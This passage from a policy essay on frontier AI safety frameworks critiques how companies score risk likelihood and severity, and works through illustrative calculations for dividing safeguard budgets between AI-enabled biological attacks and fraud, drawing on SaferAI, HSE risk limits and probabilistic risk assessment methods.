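Stelling and colleagues, mostly at SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI got 33 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

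Companies received some of their lowest scores for likelihood. None stated the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability, and none published probability or severity scores for its threat models. Ten of the twelve did little or nothing to track outside changes such as the abilities of threat actors. So a company could follow its framework exactly without noticing that the number of potential attackers had doubled.

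The assessment also found that Meta's 2025 framework was an exception to the neglect of fraud. It listed widespread economic damage from "scaled long-form fraud and scams" among the catastrophic outcomes Meta wanted to prevent. A company can therefore include fraud in a framework about catastrophes if it counts the total damage.

These scores measure companies' written commitments, not how well the companies carry them out. They also cover the 2025 versions of the frameworks, from before Anthropic rewrote its policy. SaferAI assessed G42's framework after helping to write it.

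Collman and colleagues, writing in a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that advanced AI could well cause human extinction and that the frameworks understate extreme risks. But they make much the same complaint about numbers. None of the five frameworks they reviewed, all from early 2025 or before, set out a process for estimating probabilities or stated how much residual risk was acceptable. They want companies to estimate total risk, including dangers nobody has thought of, and suspect that companies avoid this because an honest figure would scare off investors and alarm politicians.

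An estimate of the risk from dangers nobody has thought of would be mostly guesswork, and a company under commercial pressure could guess low. Published guesses are still useful because others can challenge them, as Mowshowitz did with Anthropic's figures for novel weapons.

In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh focuses on severity and argues that Anthropic's first policy did not clearly justify the figures it used to describe a catastrophe. Choosing such a figure involves judgements about the value of human life, and she asks who has the authority to make them. Anthropic has since dropped the figures, but it still has to make those judgements whenever it decides what counts as catastrophic.

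Kasirzadeh also points out that several models could together cause a catastrophe that none would cause alone. This matters for fraud, because ten companies could each contribute a modest share of an enormous total, and each could reasonably say that its share was below the threshold.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Better evidence would resolve some of these disputes, but others would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities.

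| Dispute | What evidence could show | What would still be a matter of values |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the worst attacks dominate expected harm | How quickly probability falls as deaths rise | Whether to count people who haven't been born |
| Whether AI companies should leave fraud to others | Who can prevent it most cheaply | How responsible a company is for crimes its product makes easier |
| Whether fear distorts priorities | Whether effort follows estimates of probability | Whether reducing public fear is worth paying for in itself |
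| Whether fraud deserves extra weight | Who the victims are and how badly they suffer | How much priority to give people who are already worse off |

Some disputes mix questions of fact with value judgements. Many people feel that 10,000 deaths in one week are worse than 10,000 deaths spread over ten years. Part of that is factual, because a sudden disaster can overwhelm hospitals and cause further deaths that a slower one wouldn't. But once we count those extra deaths, each victim has lost as much in either case. Someone who still gives the sudden disaster more weight is making a value judgement, and a company that builds that judgement into a severity threshold should say so.

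## How would one calculate a well-calibrated division of effort?

To prevent as much harm as possible, a company should move effort between threats until the last unit of effort on each prevents the same expected harm. If another $10 million would prevent $200 million of fraud but only $50 million of expected harm from pathogens, some of the pathogen budget should go to preventing fraud. Effort includes staff time and computing power as well as money.

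In symbols, let H be the yearly expected harm from a threat before safeguards, and r(x) the share of it that x dollars of effort removes. For two threats, a fixed budget removes the most harm when:

H₁ × r₁′(x₁) = H₂ × r₂′(x₂)

Here r′ is the extra share that the next dollar removes. If the left side were larger, moving a dollar from the second threat to the first would prevent more harm. A threat gets no money if its first dollar would prevent less harm than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

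This can give a different answer from ranking threats by size. Suppose one threat does $50 billion of harm a year and another does $2 billion. If the next $10 million would remove 0.1 percent of the larger threat ($50 million) but 5 percent of the smaller one ($100 million), the money should go to the smaller one. A large threat may be hard to reduce because the attackers don't need AI, or because the company has already taken the cheap precautions.

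### Two threats on one scale

Righetti estimated that AI past both of his capability thresholds would add about $100 billion a year in expected harm from lone-actor epidemics, before safeguards. Nobody has a comparable estimate for crime for profit, so this section assumes that AI adds $10 billion a year. That is about eleven times the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025, but it has to cover the whole world, unreported losses and the extra cost of defence.

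On these figures, the biological threat is ten times larger. But the biological estimate is proportional to the attempt rate, so if the true rate in every group is a tenth of Righetti's estimate, the added biological harm is $10 billion and the threats are equal. At any lower rate, crime for profit is the larger threat. In his AI scenario, Righetti puts the rate for science graduates at 0.06 attempts per million capable people a year. Their break-even rate is therefore 0.006 per million, or one attempt a year for every 167 million people able to carry one out.

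Righetti's 90 percent intervals for biology PhDs and science graduates run from a tenth to ten times his central estimates, so the break-even rate is at the very bottom of his range. A tie looks more likely with the rate in his appendix, which is one in a billion, doubled in the AI scenario. If that rate applies to everyone without a biology PhD, the added harm falls to about $14 billion, only slightly more than the figure for crime.

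The break-even point also depends on other assumptions. Using the average of Righetti's simulations instead of the median would raise the biological harm to roughly $400 billion, and the threats would then be equal if the attempt rate were a fortieth of his estimate. With the median, if AI adds $50 billion a year to crime for profit rather than $10 billion, the threats are equal at half his estimate.

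### From total harm to harm a company can remove

The next step is to estimate how much of each threat a company's safeguards could remove. All the inputs in this table are illustrative assumptions except Righetti's $100 billion, and the remaining figures are calculated from the inputs.

| | Biological attacks | Crime for profit |
|---|---|---|
| Added harm per year before safeguards | $100 billion (Righetti) | $10 billion (assumed) |
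| Most that safeguards could block | 60% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) |
| Blocked harm that happens anyway through other models | 70% (assumed) | 40% (assumed) |
| Harm the company can remove | $18 billion (calculated) | $3 billion (calculated) |
| Effect of each $10 million of effort | Removes half of what is still removable (assumed) | The same (assumed) |
| Cost of each $10 million of effort, including the cost to legitimate users | $300 million (assumed) | $100 million (assumed) |

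Displacement is higher for biology in this calculation because patient attackers are more likely than fraudsters to switch to an open model. After accounting for displacement, the biological threat is only six times as large as the criminal one, and the break-even attempt rate rises from a tenth of Righetti's estimate to a sixth.

The easiest measures usually come first, and each later one achieves less. Without these diminishing returns, the whole budget would still go to biology. The table below shows how much harm each successive $10 million removes, before counting the burden on users.

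| $10 million unit | Biological attacks | Crime for profit |
|---|---|---|
| First | $9 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Second | $4.5 billion | $750 million |
| Third | $2.25 billion | $375 million |
| Fourth | $1.13 billion | $188 million |
| Fifth | $563 million | $94 million |
| Sixth | $281 million | $47 million |

A company with $100 million can divide it by spending each $10 million unit where it removes the most additional harm. It spends the first three units on biology and the fourth on crime. By the end, it has spent six on biology and four on crime, even though one threat began ten times larger than the other. This is the best division, and it removes $20.5 billion of harm, compared with $18 billion if everything goes to biology.

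The cost to legitimate users determines when to stop adding effort. The sixth unit on biology removes $281 million of harm but costs $300 million, mostly in delayed or abandoned research, so the company shouldn't spend it. The fifth unit on crime also costs more than the harm it removes. The best plan is now five units on biology and four on crime, with $10 million unspent.

The next table repeats the calculation for other attempt rates, with a limit of ten units.

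| True attempt rate | Added biological harm | Units on biology | Units on crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the estimate | $1 trillion | 8 | 2 |
| As estimated | $100 billion | 5 | 4 |
| A tenth of the estimate | $10 billion | 2 | 4 |
| A hundredth of the estimate | $1 billion | 0 | 4 |

When the two threats are equal in size, crime gets twice as much effort because safeguards against it burden users less and lose less of their effect to displacement. Biology gets no effort below about a thirtieth of Righetti's estimate. But between the top row and the third, the attempt rate falls a hundredfold while biological effort falls only fourfold, so the best division of effort is much less sensitive to the attempt rate than the ranking is.

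The best division of effort also does not depend much on the displacement figures. If 40 percent of blocked biological harm and 70 percent of blocked crime happened anyway through other models, the best plan at the estimated attempt rate would be to spend six units of effort on biology and three on crime.

The assumption of steadily diminishing returns is more questionable. A patient attacker needs only one reliable jailbreak, so blocking nine of ten known jailbreaks might achieve very little, and blocking the tenth might achieve a lot. In that case, a company that judged each unit of effort separately could stop too early. It would do better to compare complete packages of safeguards, including one that blocks every known jailbreak.

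### Why $100 billion a year is not a severity threshold

Righetti compares his $100 billion figure with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and concludes that his scenario meets it. The conclusion is right, but OpenAI's figure is the damage an outcome does if it happens, whereas Righetti's is an expected yearly loss, which averages a rare, enormous loss over many years in which nothing happens.

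Righetti assumes an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, which would cost about $22 trillion at his value of $8.75 million per life. Such an epidemic would exceed OpenAI's bar even if it happened only once in a million years, an expected loss of $22 million a year. Small thefts that together reliably cost $100 billion a year would have the same expected loss as Righetti's scenario, but OpenAI's criteria would probably still exclude them.

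A severity threshold can therefore help a company decide which outcomes to study, but not how to divide its budget among them.

### What existing methods can supply

Nuclear engineers and space agencies have used probabilistic risk assessment for decades. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to a disaster, estimate how likely each sequence is, and combine the results. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to general-purpose AI. Assessors start with what a system can do, trace how that could lead to harm in society, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

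Wisakanto and colleagues ask for estimates of likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as ones spanning a factor of ten, because AI has too little history to support exact figures. That is sensible, but a tenfold band is as wide as the gap between the two threats in the example. Such bands can separate threats that differ by a factor of 1,000, but closer comparisons need a range for each input and a check on which inputs change the decision.

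Quantitative models of cyber misuse are more specific. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative attacks.
2. Break each one down into the terms of an expected-harm formula, including every step the attackers must complete.
3. Estimate these numbers for a world with little or no AI.
4. Choose test scores that indicate how capable an AI system is.
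5. Ask experts how an AI system with a given score would change each number.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, keeping the uncertainty.

In the nine models that Murray and colleagues built this way, the AI of 2025 increased risk most for phishing by low-skilled attackers. In the ransomware models, successful attacks rose sharply against small companies but only modestly against large ones. These results suggest that safeguards against simple, high-volume attacks deserve more attention than they would get from a focus on the most skilled attackers.

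But the simulated experts behind most of these estimates may underestimate the increase in risk. For ransomware against smaller companies, human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. An error of that size in the $10 billion assumed for crime would be enough to make the two threats in the example equal.

The cyber models also leave out how defenders might respond. They estimate H, the harm that attackers do with AI, but not how much a company's safeguards would reduce it. To divide effort well, a company also needs r′, the effect of the next dollar it spends. It could get some evidence by testing a safeguard on some accounts before others and comparing how much crime follows, if it could detect the crime and offenders didn't switch accounts.

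Regulators in other industries plot the risk of deaths on an F/N diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, how often accidents kill at least that many people. A downward-sloping line marks the limit, so accidents that would kill more people have to be rarer.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets one point on such a line in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document on chemical sites that the agency has since withdrawn, extends this point into a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales. Frequency multiplied by deaths is then the same everywhere along the line:

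1/5,000 × 50 = 0.01

For an accident that kills at least 10,000 people, the limit is 0.01 divided by 10,000 per year, or once in a million years. The guidance puts the "broadly acceptable" line 100 times lower, which would be once in 100 million years.

In Righetti's AI scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people is about 1 percent. That is 10,000 times HSE's limit, and it would still be 1,000 times the limit if the attempt rate were a tenth of his estimate. HSE's limit applies to one industrial site, while Righetti's figure covers every AI model in the world, so the comparison is harsh. But even if the risk were divided equally among ten companies, each would still be far above the limit.

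Other regulators set very different limits on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. An AI company that could choose its own limit could therefore justify almost any result.

An F/N diagram also can't divide a budget between pathogens and fraud, since fraud rarely kills anyone and wouldn't appear on it. A limit on risk mainly helps decide whether a product should be on sale. In the worked example, no amount of safeguard spending would reduce biological harm below $82 billion a year. Under a limit of $50 billion, the company couldn't release the model, however it divided its budget.

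British safety law has another test, closer to the marginal rule. A chemical company must adopt a sensible precaution unless the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. HSE's guidance values a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. It also cites a suggestion that, for the highest tolerable risks, costs up to ten times the benefit could be reasonable. In the worked example, a factor of ten would justify nine units on biology instead of five, if the company had enough money.

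That factor is a deliberate bias towards safety, which a company could also apply to fraud. HSE is more cautious about giving accidents extra weight simply for being large. In its guidance, HSE notes that research had questioned this practice and tells inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead.

### Dividing effort when the rates are unknown

Much like the frontier safety frameworks, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* recommends assuming that an event will happen and considering only its consequences when its likelihood is highly uncertain. This is reasonable for deciding whether a factory needs a precaution, but it doesn't help divide effort between two uncertain disasters. Treating both as certain gives priority to the more severe one, even if it is a million times less likely.

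A company could instead plan for a range of attempt rates. Suppose it thinks Righetti's estimate, a tenth of it and ten times it are equally likely. The average harm is then ($10 billion + $100 billion + $1 trillion) ÷ 3, or $370 billion a year, and the best plan puts seven units into biology and three into crime.

Most of that average comes from the highest rate. If the company gave the highest rate only a 5 percent chance and divided the rest equally between the other two, the average would fall to about $100 billion. The company should therefore publish its reasons for the highest rate, because that rate affects the average far more than the lowest one does.

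The best plan puts at least two units into biology and at least two into crime at every rate from a tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate. The company can therefore commit those four units now and debate how to divide the other six.

Better data on attempts could be worth more than another safeguard. If the three rates are equally likely, learning the true one before dividing the budget would be worth about $500 million a year on average in the example, five times the budget. Three-quarters of that gain comes from the case where the rate is low, because the company would learn that blocking scientists' work brings little benefit and would stop doing it.

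AI companies can't collect all of this data themselves. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on malicious actors and their aims. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that databases of AI incidents don't fill the gap, because reporting is voluntary and the databases are hard to combine. A government could share a range for the number of serious plots without revealing who was behind them.

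Safeguards that work against several threats are also valuable when nobody knows which threat is larger. $563 million of removable biological harm and $188 million of removable crime remain after the nine units in the example. Suppose better detection of jailbreaks would halve both and cost $300 million, including costs to users. It would prevent $281 million of biological harm and $94 million of crime. Neither benefit alone would justify the cost, but together they are worth $375 million.

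A company that assesses each threat separately could reject a safeguard that is worthwhile only because it helps against two threats at once. Possible examples are stronger account security, checks on resold accounts and faster information sharing between companies.

### Revising the estimate as evidence arrives

A company can decide in advance how new attempts, or their absence, will change its estimates. With rounded inputs, Righetti's AI scenario implies about 0.07 attempts a year by people able to carry one out, or one every 15 years. Suppose the company starts again with the three equally likely rates and assumes that the authorities would detect and report every attempt. It can then use Bayes' rule to give more weight to rates that fit the evidence. The table shows what it should conclude.

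| Evidence | Expected biological harm per year | Units on biology | Units on crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | $370 billion | 7 | 3 |
| Five years without an attempt | $66 billion | 5 | 4 |
| One attempt in the first year | $845 billion | 8 | 2 |

If the authorities would detect only half of all attempts, five years with no known attempts would reduce the expected harm to $136 billion instead of $66 billion. The lack of known attempts is therefore reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed one.

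Different kinds of near miss need to be counted separately because they can provide evidence about different parts of the formula. A plot by someone who wanted an epidemic but lacked the skill is some evidence of willingness, while an unexploited gap in a company's filters is better evidence of how likely a safeguard is to fail. If the company counted both as "incidents", it could raise the wrong estimate and strengthen the wrong defence.

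### What a framework could change

The simplest change would be for companies to publish likelihood estimates with the reasons for them. For each threat, they could give ranges for the number of people able to act, the share who try, their chance of success and the damage. Anthropic has already published probabilities for novel weapons. The EU's Code of Practice asks for risk estimates too, but Ziosi and colleagues note that it accepts a qualitative score such as "moderate", which nobody can compare across threats.

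*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies state a limit on risk, ideally as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Where damage is hard to measure, a company could instead limit the probability of a specified event. The paper's example is a chance of no more than 10 percent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

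The company would then turn the limit into pairs of measurements, one of danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, and one of protection, such as how often a safeguard stops an attack. When the first reaches a set level, the second must reach its own, or development stops. This would keep the convenience of capability thresholds while showing how much risk each one is meant to allow.

One objection is that published numbers would look more certain than they are. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and mislead people who use it to allocate resources. Publishing ranges reduces this problem, especially if the company also states what estimate would change its decision. A reader who knows that the priorities would reverse if the attempt rate were a tenth of the estimate can see how confident the company needs to be in that estimate.

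To counter companies' incentive to give low estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate different steps, so that no one can easily steer the final result. Campos and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the limits through a democratic process. Neither measure would fully remove the incentive, because the company would still supply much of the evidence.

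Some details could also help attackers. Righetti deliberately leaves out specifics about which viruses might cause an epidemic. A company could do the same, publishing the overall range and giving the full analysis to a government evaluator.

A cumulative-harm threshold would cover the crimes that current frameworks miss. It might apply the $1 billion figure from California's law to the total losses a model is likely to add in a year, however many incidents cause them.

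Because such a threshold adds up small losses, it could cover almost any popular product. The framework could reduce this problem by counting only losses that would not have happened without the model. It could also make the response proportionate, so that a model that helps swindlers might trigger better account monitoring, public reporting and cooperation with banks rather than a ban on its release.

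Companies could measure the added losses by reviewing random samples of accounts and comparing known offenders' results with and without AI, but the first estimates would be rough. A company might avoid looking for fraud if finding it could trigger new duties, so an outside auditor would need to check the sampling.

The choice of baseline creates another problem, because every company could find that its own marginal risk is close to zero. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could then behave recklessly in part because they expect competitors to do so. A threshold for the industry's combined effect, with duties shared according to use, would avoid this, but someone would have to collect data from competing companies.

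Koessler and colleagues also think limits on risk are especially justified when a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held accountable. Fraud usually meets neither condition. This is a good reason for attaching milder duties to a cumulative threshold, but not for leaving the total unmeasured.

Frameworks could also require companies to report how they divide their effort and how often their safeguards block legitimate users. Spending is a poor measure of protection, and a detailed budget might show attackers where defences are weak. Publishing only broad shares of spending, after a delay, would reveal less and still let outsiders see whether a company's spending follows its own estimates.

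Finally, a company could write the rules for revising those estimates into the framework itself. It might promise a new assessment within 30 days of a credible attempt or a serious safeguard failure, and at least once a year otherwise. Setting the rules beforehand limits the risk that a vivid case would draw money away from less conspicuous threats. In the example, an attempted attack more than doubles the expected biological harm but moves only one of the ten units.
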